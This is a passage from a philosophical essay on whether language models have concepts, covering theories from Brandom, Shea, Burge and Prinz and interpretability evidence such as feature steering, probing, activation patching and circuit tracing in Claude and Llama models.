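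A critic can argue that language models never vouch for anything. They produce "It is green" in some contexts and "It looks green" in others, but it doesn't matter to them if the tie is blue. To be answerable for a claim, one apparently has to mind being wrong, which would bring back Haugeland's idea that understanding requires care. An inferential theory might therefore exclude language models for much the same reason as the theories it was supposed to replace.

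One reply is that a commitment is a status, not a feeling. A tenant who signs a lease owes the rent even if they don't care about it, and a company can owe money although it has no feelings. Brandom elsewhere compares conversation to a game in which the participants keep score of each other's commitments. People could keep score for a chatbot too. But a parrot that says "I agree" to a landlord owes no rent, so the status must depend on something about the speaker.

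The most plausible candidate is the ability to respond to reasons, which we can test without knowing what the speaker feels. Suppose a model has said that 91 is prime, and someone shows it that 7 × 13 is 91. It should withdraw the claim and anything it had concluded from it. But it shouldn't withdraw the claim that 97 is prime just because the user sounds unhappy. A model that backed down equally readily in both cases would be responding to disapproval rather than to reasons, which on Brandom's account would be good evidence that it wasn't making claims.

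Grace Helton has argued that a thinker who believes something must be able to revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed after training, which might seem to rule out such revision. Goldstein and Levinstein respond that models adapt to new information within a conversation, even though they may lose it afterward. A model's commitments might then last only as long as the conversation. That is a strange way to hold a belief, but a person who forgot every evening what they had said that day could still have meant it at the time.

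The commitment objection therefore shows that a concept user must treat some things as reasons and others as mistakes, and may also need to value getting things right. Chalmers's Vulcans would value getting things right without feeling anything, so the objection gives little support to the claim that concepts require feeling. It gives more support to the claim that concepts require goals or something else that plays the same role as caring.

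### Whether a thinker has to be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT fails because it doesn't respond to evidence in the right way. Their argument has two premises:

1. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.

If ChatGPT thought, it would be rational by the first premise but not by the second, so the two premises together imply that it doesn't think. Neither premise is about feelings, senses or bodies, and the argument could be sound even if everything Chalmers says about pure thinkers is right.

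The argument depends on how much rationality the first premise demands. People ignore evidence, remember events that never happened and see patterns in random data, so thinking can't require constant rationality. "By nature" may allow for exceptions, just as dogs have four legs by nature although some have three. The second premise must then mean that ChatGPT isn't the kind of thing that responds to evidence, and a list of its mistakes wouldn't establish that. Language models have also become much better at checking and correcting their own work since 2024, which makes the second premise harder to defend.

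Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the argument for another reason. They propose that language models might think purely by association, which is neither rational nor irrational. The thought of salt can bring pepper to mind, for example, without being a reason to believe anything about pepper. They hold that language models, if they think at all, probably think this way.

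Their proposal would allow that language models have thoughts, but anyone who agrees with Brandom would have to deny that those thoughts are conceptual. Association is roughly what the trained parrot has, since red things make it say "red" but it infers nothing from this. A mind that worked only by association would never treat one thing as a reason for another, so it might have thoughts of a kind but no conceptual thought.

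On Piantadosi and Hill's view, however, a process can be associative at one level and inference at another. A state means AND if it interacts with the states for TRUE and FALSE the way conjunction should, whatever mechanism produces this. If a model outputs that 91 isn't prime, it matters whether the output depends on an internal step that represents 7 × 13, or only on how often "91" and "composite" appear together in text.

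## The view that the answer depends on the concept and on the definition

Some philosophers conclude that the question of whether language models have concepts has no single answer. One reason is that researchers define "concept" in different ways, so a model may have concepts under one definition and not under another. Another is that concepts differ in what a thinker needs in order to have them. Haugeland, Harnad and Brandom each proposed a condition for having concepts, and each condition suits some concepts better than others. Care seems to matter for GRIEF but not for PRIME NUMBER, and contact with the world matters more for LAVENDER than for IF. The two reasons are independent, since someone could use a single definition and still think that a model has PRIME NUMBER and lacks GRIEF.

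### Labels that call up other systems

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, starts with how people think things over. Someone in a furniture shop wonders whether a chair will fit in their car. They picture the chair, turn it around in their mind, imagine putting it in legs first with the back seat down, and conclude that it will probably fit. The question and the conclusion consist of concepts such as CHAIR, CAR and FITS, but most of the processing in between takes place in the systems this person uses for seeing and moving things.

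Shea therefore calls a concept a "plug-and-play" device. It is a label that a thinker holds in working memory, which briefly keeps a small amount of information in mind. The label combines freely with other labels, as words do in sentences. Specialized systems lack this freedom. The brain's map of space, for instance, combines places only by their spatial relations. The label also gives access to what the thinker has stored about the thing it stands for, including how it looks and smells, how to handle it, facts about it and feelings toward it.

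Simulation can give people answers that they don't reach by reasoning. In one experiment that Shea describes, people predicted when water would spill from various glasses as someone tipped them. Those who reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, and those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Similarly, many six-year-olds say that a single grain of rice weighs nothing. They change their minds when they see a grain topple a small card see-saw, and just as much when an experimenter only asks them what would happen.

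The effects of brain damage give some reason to separate the label from the stored information. People with semantic dementia lose the information, so they may be unable to say what a cup is called or what to do with it. People with semantic aphasia keep much of the information but have trouble controlling how they use it. They do fairly well on simple tasks, but distractions easily lead them to make mistakes, and they may confuse squirrels with nuts.

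Concepts can call up feelings, among other things. Shea describes planning dinner while sitting at a desk. A tomato salad with mint comes to mind, but the imagined taste is not good, so green beans replace the mint. On this account, affect provides information about the options, much as sight does, but isn't what makes thought possible. That suggests a more modest version of the premise that conceptual thought requires an affective life, in which a thinker without affect would lose one kind of information and any conclusions that depend on it.

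### Whether language models fail the test

Fisher's *Distinctively Human* applies Shea's account to language models, using lavender as an example. Anyone who knows that lavender is a purple plant can infer that some plants are purple, using only general rules of reasoning. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can also picture it there, imagine hearing bees when leaving the house each morning, and recall that it grows well facing south. Memories of picking the flowers and filling scented bags may bring back happiness or nostalgia. This person can decide to plant the lavender without first putting any of this into sentences.

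When Fisher asked ChatGPT about planting lavender, it gave a helpful list of pros and cons. Fisher argues that it can't have produced the list in the way a person would. It can't see, smell or pick lavender, so it can't simulate doing so. It also seems to have nothing like long-term memory, so it generates strings of words that happen to express facts about lavender rather than recalling those facts. Fisher concludes that language models fail the "plug-and-playability" test for genuinely possessing concepts, but leaves open whether they share people's ability to reason abstractly.

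The point about memory is the weaker of the two. A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and a model that isn't consulting documents must get its information about lavender from those weights. Whether it retrieves this information the way people retrieve memories depends on its internal workings, which Fisher treats as a black box.

The point about the senses is stronger, but it leaves unclear how many connections a concept needs. A person born without a sense of smell has connected LAVENDER to sight and touch but not to scent. Shea also mentions people with no conscious mental images, who seem to solve puzzles about rotated shapes using simulations they aren't aware of. If a person can have a concept despite lacking one of the senses, and if simulation doesn't have to be conscious, then the test needs a minimum number of connections, and it is hard to choose one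 that isn't arbitrary.

Shea, replying in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current models can't simulate situations as people do, and finds it unclear whether they have evaluative representations, "much less affective responses". Although models lack sensory systems, a model may have a specialized representation of color in which it could run simulations, if it has learned from text how similar the colors are to one another.

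Shea's main reply is that "concept" is a theoretical term, which people can define in more than one way. One definition would require everything that goes into human deliberation, including varied stores of information, working memory, control over attention, and a mental workspace where different kinds of information affect one another. A much less demanding definition might require only that the thinker can combine representations freely. It covers more thinkers, including young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals. But having concepts in this sense doesn't enable a thinker to work things out by simulation. Shea doesn't argue that either definition is correct, and recommends that people say which features they have in mind and what those features explain.

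Shea allows that free combination might not be essential to concepts. *Concepts at the Interface* introduces concepts by example, as the parts of the thoughts people have when they deliberate. If those parts turned out to combine less freely than Shea thinks, the theory would need correcting, but it would still be about the same things.

It is hard to say which information belongs to a concept. Machery (2026), reviewing Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*, points out that thinking about cats can make a person think about poetry. If the concept CAT gives access to everything it can bring to mind, almost anything the person knows belongs to it. If it gives access only to information about cats, Shea has to explain what makes a skill such as picking up a cat "about" cats. Nostalgia raises the same problem, because it might be part of someone's concept LAVENDER or only an effect of it. If it is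 only an effect, being incapable of nostalgia would not prevent a thinker from having the whole concept. Shea sees no deep issue in whether we count the label alone as the concept or include what it retrieves, as long as we make clear which we mean.

### Understanding as a travelling concept

Stokhof takes a similar view of UNDERSTANDING, but traces the differences to people's practices rather than to theories. On this view, UNDERSTANDING is a "travelling concept", one that people use in many practices and adjust to each, while it remains recognizably the same. People may explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment failed or how calculus works, and it would be strange to say that only one of these is a real explanation. What counts as understanding calculus also depends on who is learning it, but in nearly every case it includes being able to use it, for example to solve problems or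 work out the path of a spacecraft.

People first applied the concept of understanding to one another, and Stokhof thinks it tends to stay connected to other things people do, such as responding, caring and deciding. Stokhof's watch gives an hourly reminder to stand up, even when its owner is ill and shouldn't. The watch responds to the time but can't work out what the wider situation calls for, and Stokhof denies that it understands.

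On this view, chatbots can't understand language as people do, because human understanding involves acting with a body as well as speaking. Anyone who still calls what chatbots do "understanding" is "forking the concept", giving one word two uses. Stokhof leaves open whether machines that could both speak and act would reunite the two uses. A chatbot might console a friend with a letter, and a person might do so with a silent embrace. We can call both consoling, but no existing rule determines whether the difference in how they do it matters.

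*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) deliberately distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. It denies that language models have the human kind. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers in different disciplines use words like "understanding" differently and risk talking past one another. Explicit distinctions like this paper's help with that problem.

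People usually have a reason for asking whether a model understands something, and that reason gives them grounds for choosing one definition over another. A hospital asking whether a chatbot understands a drug's side effects needs to know whether the chatbot's answers will be right in unusual cases. A bereaved person who asks whether the chatbot understands may want to know whether it has any idea what they are going through. One could reasonably answer "yes" to the hospital and "no" to the bereaved person about the same chatbot.

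### Numbers, feelings and values

The concept PRIME NUMBER has no evident tie to feeling. Barsalou holds that human concepts have a sensory basis, but according to Chalmers, this view isn't widely accepted for mathematics. Even if mathematical concepts had a sensory basis, that wouldn't make them depend on emotion.

A thinker doesn't always need to have undergone something to have a concept of it. A doctor, for example, can have the concept of a disease without ever having caught it. GRIEF and PAIN are concepts of feelings, and it is natural to suppose that only those who have had the feelings can have the concepts. If so, it must be because something about feelings is available only to those who have them.

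Evaluative concepts such as WRONG and CRUEL may depend on emotion in another way. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgments consist at least partly in emotional responses. In the 2007 book *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that to think stealing is wrong is to have a sentiment against it, which is a disposition to feel certain emotions. Someone with this sentiment tends to feel guilty if they steal and angry if another person does. They can judge that a Roman emperor was wrong to murder his brother without feeling anything at the time.

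If Prinz is right, WRONG could be harder than GRIEF for a thinker without emotions to have. GRIEF is about an emotion, and a thinker can often think about something without having it. But on Prinz's view, an emotional disposition is part of judging that an action is wrong. A system with no such dispositions could then know that people disapprove of theft and predict what else they would disapprove of, but it could not judge for itself that an action was wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare noticed that people sometimes use moral words in a similar way, as if in inverted commas, when they call something good and mean only that other people call it good.

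Sentimentalism explains why moral judgments usually move people. If someone says that hurting dogs is wrong but watches others do it with complete indifference, we may doubt that they mean it. Opponents of sentimentalism reply that WRONG also has a role in reasoning. If it is wrong for someone to break a promise, they have a reason not to break it, and the same is true of anyone else in the same situation. Chalmers's Vulcans, who value things without any good or bad feelings, could apparently reason this way and act on their conclusions.

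What the theory implies for machines also depends on what emotions are. In other work, Prinz follows William James and holds that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. Something with no body would then have no moral concepts. A sentimentalist who defined emotions by what they do could accept that a machine disapproved of theft if it had states that worked the way guilt and anger do.

The concept CRUEL is used both to describe an action and to condemn it. The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share the outlook behind such a concept might be unable to tell which new cases it applied to. People may call it cruel to pull a cat's tail, to mock a student's stammer, or to promise a lonely parent a visit and not turn up. These actions have little in common apart from what people find bad about them. McDowell's argument suggests testing whether a system that feels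 nothing can classify new cases as well as people can. If it can, either outsiders can learn the pattern, or something other than felt disapproval can guide classification as the outlook does. Recognizing cruel actions would then not require feeling, though condemning them still might.

### Having part of a concept

There are many intermediate cases between fully having a concept and lacking it. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that a simple distinction between having and lacking a concept can't explain how people learn concepts. For example, a child who can recite the numbers up to ten but can't yet hand over exactly four blocks doesn't clearly have or clearly lack the concept of four.

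*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes the best-known case of partial understanding. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that stiff joints are a symptom. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

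Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers certain complaints outside the joints. There, his fear could be correct, and it wouldn't be a fear about arthritis. Like Putnam's Twin Earth, the example changes only the man's surroundings, but Burge concludes that people's thoughts, as well as the meanings of their words, depend partly on their community. In our community, the man has the concept ARTHRITIS even though he is wrong about something as basic as where arthritis can occur. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, says that Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that someone can think with a concept they haven't mastered.

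A language model's words might likewise get their reference from its community, as Mandelkern and Linzen argued. But Burge assumes that the man has a fear and shows which concept it involves. He doesn't show that something that produces the same words has a fear or any other thought.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deferring to others, as the man defers to his doctor, could make up for a model's lack of intentions. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, argue that people can share the content of a word without deferring to anyone, so a model's failure to defer wouldn't matter. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another view, that a thinker's uses of a concept can be correct or incorrect as long as other people can assess them. Language models plausibly meet this condition, both in training and afterward. But a trained parrot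 meets it too, since its owner can tell it that it has called a green thing red. Burge's patient does more than the parrot, because he changes his mind and asks a new question.

The man's ignorance is also roughly the reverse of a language model's. He has had aching joints for years but is wrong about the definition of arthritis, whereas the model can give the definition, symptoms and treatments but has no joints. A doctor can correct the man without having arthritis, but a model would have to defer to people who have grieved about what grief is like, and their descriptions would not give it the experience.

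A thinker can also have part of a concept of a feeling by knowing how it relates to other feelings. Grief is a response to a loss, whereas fear concerns something that may still happen. Grief also differs from guilt because someone can grieve without having done anything wrong. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* suggests that language models approximate human concepts through relationships of this kind, though not specifically for feelings. A thinker who knew enough of these relationships could distinguish grief from all other feelings without ever having felt it.

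### What Mary would be missing

The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary helps show what such a thinker lacks. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about color and color vision from black-and-white books and screens. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Most people think she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue that physics leaves out some facts, but he later abandoned that conclusion.

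Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. Some say she acquires a new concept of red, which people can get only by seeing the color. David Lewis thought she instead gains the ability to recognize, remember and imagine the experience. Derek Ball has argued that no concepts are available only through experience, and that Mary could have had the concept RED in her room because she shared a language with people who could see red. Mary could already wonder what it was like to see red, which supports Ball's view. Seeing the tomato answers her question, and that would be hard to explain if she hadn't been thinking about the same color all along.

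Suppose a second Mary has read everything ever written about bereavement but has never felt an emotion. She can say who is likely to grieve, what tends to help, and how grief differs from depression. If she then acquires the capacity to feel and loses a friend, she can recognize grief in herself, remember it, and compare other people's accounts with it. It seems natural to say she already had the concept GRIEF and has now filled a gap in it. Someone who thinks the concept requires the ability to recognize grief in oneself will say she previously had only a concept of how grieving people behave.

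Both Marys are in a better position than a language model that has never experienced anything. The first Mary had seen black, white and gray, so she knew what it was for something to look a certain way and could think of red as another way for things to look. The second had presumably seen colors, heard music and tasted food. A model with no experience would have no example to start from. It might have as much information as Mary about the causes and effects of grief, but it would have learned the phrase "what it is like" only from the way people use it.

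### What a model could do with narrow concepts

Saying that a model has concepts in one sense but not in another can seem evasive. One way to check is to stop using the word "concept" and see what people still disagree about. Fisher and Shea would have little left to argue over, since they agree that current models don't simulate situations as people do. Lemelin would still disagree with Piantadosi and Hill, because he thinks a system that lacks care is doing something different even when it gives the same answers. Factual disputes would also remain about whether models build their sentences from reusable parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should settle questions like this by studying models' representations, not by thought experiments alone.

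Suppose a language model has concepts in Shea's narrow sense. It can combine them freely and draw the right conclusions, and its words refer to the same things as people's words, but it has no senses and no affect. The table shows what this would mean for four concepts.

| Concept | What the model could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME NUMBER | Sort numbers, follow proofs and find new ones | Nothing obvious |
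| LAVENDER | Recommend where to plant it and explain why | Recognize or imagine the scent |
| GRIEF | Work out who is likely to grieve, and tell grief from guilt | Recognize grief in itself or remember what it was like |
| WRONG | Apply moral principles and predict people's judgments | Feel disapproval and so, according to Prinz, judge anything to be wrong |

Calling all this "having concepts" would mislead anyone who then expected the abilities in the last column, just as refusing to call it that would mislead anyone who then expected failure at the tasks in the middle column. Even Shea's most demanding definition treats affect as one source of information among several, so a lack of affect alone wouldn't show that a model had no concepts.

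The more interesting question is whether simulation lets people reach conclusions that a language model couldn't reach some other way. People who imagine tipping the glass do better than people who reason about it, but a language model with access to a computer could write a program to simulate the water and use the result, which is similar to what the person in the furniture shop does. Shea accepts that engineers may be able to add specialized systems to language models, but thinks it may be critical to combine their results in one overall representation of a situation. Someone who pictures the chair in the car may suddenly realize that there will be no room for the children. A program that calculated only whether the chair would fit wouldn't reveal that problem.

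Feelings are harder to replace with a program. Someone who wonders whether to tell a grieving friend an awkward truth can imagine hearing it themselves and notice that it hurts. A model without affect would have to rely on what people have written about similar situations. If Shea is right about what simulation adds, that should work well for common situations and less well for those that nobody has described. If models did as well as people even in the latter, either writing would have to contain more information about feelings than expected, or something in the models would have to play the role that affect plays in people.

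## Whether language models contain internal states that work as concepts

Researchers who have a language model's weights can record everything that happens inside it, change any part of that activity, and run the model again. They can therefore investigate whether a model that writes about lavender contains something that works as the concept LAVENDER or relies only on word statistics, such as how often "lavender" appears near "purple". The answer matters most to inferential theories, on which having concepts requires internal steps that amount to reasoning, and to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, which depends on the premise that no concepts explain a model's words.

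### What an internal concept would have to do

Texts can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by its English name, by its Chinese name, or as the orange bridge in San Francisco. A model with a concept of the bridge should have an internal state that responds to all these expressions. The state should respond to little else, since one that was equally active for the Brooklyn Bridge would be at best a concept of bridges in general. Changing the state should also change what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz discuss these requirements in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* as sensitivity, specificity and causal role.

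People who argue that language models contain internal states that work as concepts mainly cite a 2024 experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a state that became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. The state reached its highest levels only when the input concerned the bridge. The researchers then held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it is an AI and has no body, but this time it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Ordinary text never drives the state that high, so the experiment shows that the state can influence what Claude writes, but not how much it contributes to a normal answer.

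A state like this is usually a direction in the model's activity rather than a single artificial neuron. The activity at one layer is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the farther that point lies along the state's direction, the more active the state is. A layer can hold many more directions than it has neurons if the directions overlap slightly, so one neuron may contribute to hundreds of them. To separate the directions, researchers often train a second network to reconstruct the layer's activity from as few components as possible. They call these components features. Many features match human concepts and others don't, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method sometimes produces statistical artifacts.

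Describing each concept as a single state is also a simplification, because a word's vector varies with its context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) therefore treats a concept as a cloud of points.

If Evans was right about the generality constraint, the states should also combine. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) examined hundreds of concepts and found that researchers can steer a model with several concept directions at once. But adding directions isn't enough to meet Evans's condition. "Anna misses Ben" and "Ben misses Anna" contain the same concepts, and a sum is the same in any order, so a model also needs a way to represent who misses whom.

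### Why finding a pattern is not enough

A common way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's activity and predicts whether something is present. The simplest kind computes a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's activity at one layer, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labeled examples. Suppose a layer had only two neurons and the probe for lavender had learned w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Activity of (3, 1) would give a score of 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, which is positive and so means "lavender". Activity of (0, 2) would give a score of −3, which means "not lavender".

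A successful probe may have detected something other than the intended concept. If all the positive examples mention politicians and none of the negative ones mention people, a probe meant to detect politicians may have learned to detect people in general. Even a probe that detects the right concept may find information that the model never uses. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studied models that process both images and text, warns that probes often find features with no causal role in the model.

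Researchers have to change a pattern to find out whether a model uses it. In one method, called steering, they add a chosen activity pattern to a running model to see what it causes. *Line of Sight* took a model's average activity over images of one kind of thing and subtracted its average over images of another kind. It then added the difference while the model processed an image of the second kind, to see whether the model's caption would describe the first kind.

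Steering results also need careful interpretation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 groups of concepts and found that steering works best when the model's final output step can read the concept almost directly from its internal activity, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. A failure to steer may therefore mean only that the model stores the concept in another form or hasn't yet formed it at the layer being steered. Successful steering may also be shallow, since adding a "lavender" direction might only make the word "lavender" more likely. It would be better evidence if changing one concept changed the model's choice of a different word that depends on it.

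The network that learned Othello from records of moves provides evidence of this kind. Placing a disc in Othello can flip many others, so the record of moves doesn't directly show each disc's color. Researchers used probes to recover the whole board from the network's activity. When they changed the internal record of a disc from one color to the other, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

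### Working out a concept from its description

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu and colleagues gave language models example descriptions paired with the words they describe, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and checked whether the model answered "moon". Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, which had only been pretrained, gave the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

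Since dictionary definitions are common in training data, the model might have memorized some of these pairs. The researchers therefore tried a misleading example, which paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word. Copying from the prompt can't easily explain this, though memorization during training still could. Results were similar for different descriptions of the same concept, and the model did worse when the researchers scrambled the words in a description.

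The researchers also measured how similar the model's internal vectors for different concepts were to one another. If the vector for MOON is close to the one for SUN and far from the one for SPOON, the same should be true whichever examples come first in the prompt. They compared the arrangement of vectors after fewer examples with the arrangement after 120, and found a similarity of 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. Models that did well on the task also arranged concepts in similar ways. The more a model's arrangement resembled LLaMA3-70B's, the better it did on other tests of understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models tend to do better at everything, so this correlation doesn't show that the arrangement improves their performance.

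The arrangement also resembled human judgments. The table compares it with FastText, an older method that computes one fixed vector for each word from the words around it.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two concepts are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 91% | 78% |

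Guessing would score 33% on the odd-one-out test, and because people disagree on the answers, no method could score much above 68%. The model did worst when people had relied on color or texture, which is unsurprising because people saw pictures and the model had learned only from text. According to the study, people born blind also differ from sighted people in what they know about color.

FastText, which nobody would credit with thought, sorted 78% of the objects correctly, so a good deal of resemblance to human judgments can come from word statistics alone. According to the study, models don't necessarily use this arrangement of concepts when they produce ordinary text.

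### Testing whether the model uses the arrangement

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a similar model, Llama-3.1 70B. They found a set of directions along which the arrangement of concepts stayed nearly the same from layer to layer, starting about halfway through the model's 80 layers. They call this set a conceptual subspace and tested its role by patching, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another run.

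They ran the model once with the correct description and once with a corrupted one. Then they repaired only the part of the corrupted run that lay in the subspace:

h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

h is the model's activity at one layer, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Around layer 42, patching this subspace restored 98% of the log-probability that the right word had lost because of the corruption. Patching a random subspace of the same size restored far less.

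Removing the subspace part cut the probability of the right word by more than half at the worst-affected layers, but performance didn't collapse. With only the subspace part left, the model did almost as well as before, except in the last few layers. The subspace is therefore nearly sufficient for the task but not strictly necessary, and the model seems to have other ways to reach the same answer.

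In the test closest to the idea of a concept as a reusable component, researchers moved the difference between two concepts from one prompt to another. Suppose they record how the model's state for MOON differs from its state for SPOON after one set of examples. They then give the model a different set of examples and the description of a spoon. If they add the recorded difference, after a rotation worked out using other concepts, the model should shift toward "moon". Such shifts occurred, and were nearly as large as when the difference came from the same prompt. So what distinguishes one concept from another stays much the same when the context changes.

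Xu and colleagues found similar effects when the model had to give antonyms, capitals and the countries of landmarks, though the effects were weaker in smaller models. All these tasks end with naming something, so a critic could say that the subspace only prepares the model to say particular words, such as "moon".

### One concept in several languages

Translation can help separate a concept from the word for it, because languages have different words for the same thing. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had the model Llama 2 7B translate "book" from German into Italian in one run and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. They copied the activity at the end of the first prompt into the second run, at a chosen layer. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it gave *limone*, the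 Italian word for lemon, and at later layers it gave *libro*, the Italian word for book. Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the language but not the concept, so the model can vary one without the other.

The model might still have a separate German BOOK, French BOOK and so on, and translate between each pair. In that case, averaging its states for BOOK across several languages should produce a state it can't use. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states from prompts with five different input languages and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of LEMON. The model gave the Chinese word for book, with a higher probability than when the state came from a single language. It could also write a definition of the averaged concept. Several other models showed the same pattern.

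The averaged state belongs to no particular language, so it can't just be preparation for producing one word. But the experiment used only simple words for things people can picture. Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features carried the concept SMALL and the request for an opposite in all three languages, while separate features kept track of the language. The researchers could replace each part independently:

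- **The relation:** Replacing the features for opposites with those for synonyms made Claude give a synonym of "small" in the right language.
- **The concept:** Replacing the features for SMALL with those for HOT made it give the opposite of "hot".
- **The language:** Replacing the features for one language with those for another changed the language of the answer.

The replacement features for synonyms and HOT came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is close to what the generality constraint requires, since the same relation applies to different concepts and the same concept appears in different relations. However, the synonym features worked only when they were several times more active than normal.

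English is still the default in some ways, because the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of sharing in models trained without any English, which suggests that Claude isn't simply translating everything into English first.

It is harder to measure how many features models share across languages. Lindsey and colleagues counted the features that were active for both a paragraph and its translation, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, later noticed that this overlap grows with the length of the text, possibly because longer texts activate more features by chance. Shared features also don't ensure that a model can use what it knows in every language. Sun, Huang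 and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, describe models that can answer a question requiring several facts when it is asked in English, but fail when the same question is asked in another language.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answers "Austin", which might be a memorized association between the two cities. Instead, they found these steps:

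1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital.
3. Together, these activate features that favor the answer "Austin".

The researchers checked each step by altering it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Claude answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led Claude to give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

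"Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the Texas features matter because of what follows from them, not because they make the model say "Texas". An association between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not explain why the answer changed to "Sacramento", although the researchers did find such an association, a shortcut alongside the three steps.

The researchers traced the steps in an approximate copy of Claude with 30 million features, then tested them in Claude itself. These cases are selected successes, and the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that a language model can reach an answer through an intermediate concept, but not how often it does.

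### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three levels. They think understanding consists in seeing connections, and each level involves a different kind of connection.

| Level | What the model connects | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Many expressions of one thing | A state that responds to the thing and little else, and affects the output | Golden Gate Bridge |
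| State of the world | Concepts, to form facts | An internal record of the facts that the model relies on and, where facts change, keeps up to date | Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts, under one rule | A compact mechanism that also gives correct answers in new cases | Addition on a clock |

The example of principled understanding is a small network that researchers trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first it memorized the training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. The researchers found that it now represented each number as an angle. On this clock, 55 is about 175.2° and 71 is about 226.2°. They add up to 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Training penalized large weights, which favored one compact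 method over thousands of memorized answers.

Beckmann and Queloz warn that a language model is a "motley mix" of such mechanisms and much cruder ones, often running at the same time. Toward the end of a game, the Othello network seems to rely less on its record of the board and more on simple rules of thumb. Some language models contain a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject matter can outweigh it. These models more readily accept a valid argument about apples and edible fruit than an equally valid one with absurd premises.

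People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better able to override them and look for a single explanation. If they are right, a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. Asking whether a model "has" the concept PRIME NUMBER would also be misleading, because the answer could differ from one question about primes to another. The model may use something like the concept when it checks 97 for factors, but only a memorized fact when it says that 7 is prime.

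### Whether these are only traces of human concepts

A skeptic can accept the results of these experiments and reply that the concepts belong to the people who wrote the training text. People who think of the moon and the sun as similar write about them in similar ways, and a model that predicts their text will pick up the similarity. Durt and his co-authors gave a similar explanation for models' fluency.

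This is at least partly right about where the structure comes from. It would explain why FastText does fairly well on human similarity judgments, and why LLaMA3-70B does worst where people rely on color and texture. But where a state came from doesn't settle what it does now. Children also get many of their concepts from what other people say, and we still count those concepts as their own. A dictionary contains traces of human concepts too, but it doesn't use them to work anything out. Claude's Texas features, by contrast, help produce its answer, and replacing them changes the answer as expected.

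The skeptic's account also doesn't fit some cases. One version of the Othello network learned from random, computer-generated games. No player's thoughts could have left traces in those games, yet the network formed an internal record of the board, and changing that record affected the moves the network chose. Humans invented the rules of Othello, but the training text contained no record of the board for the network to copy.

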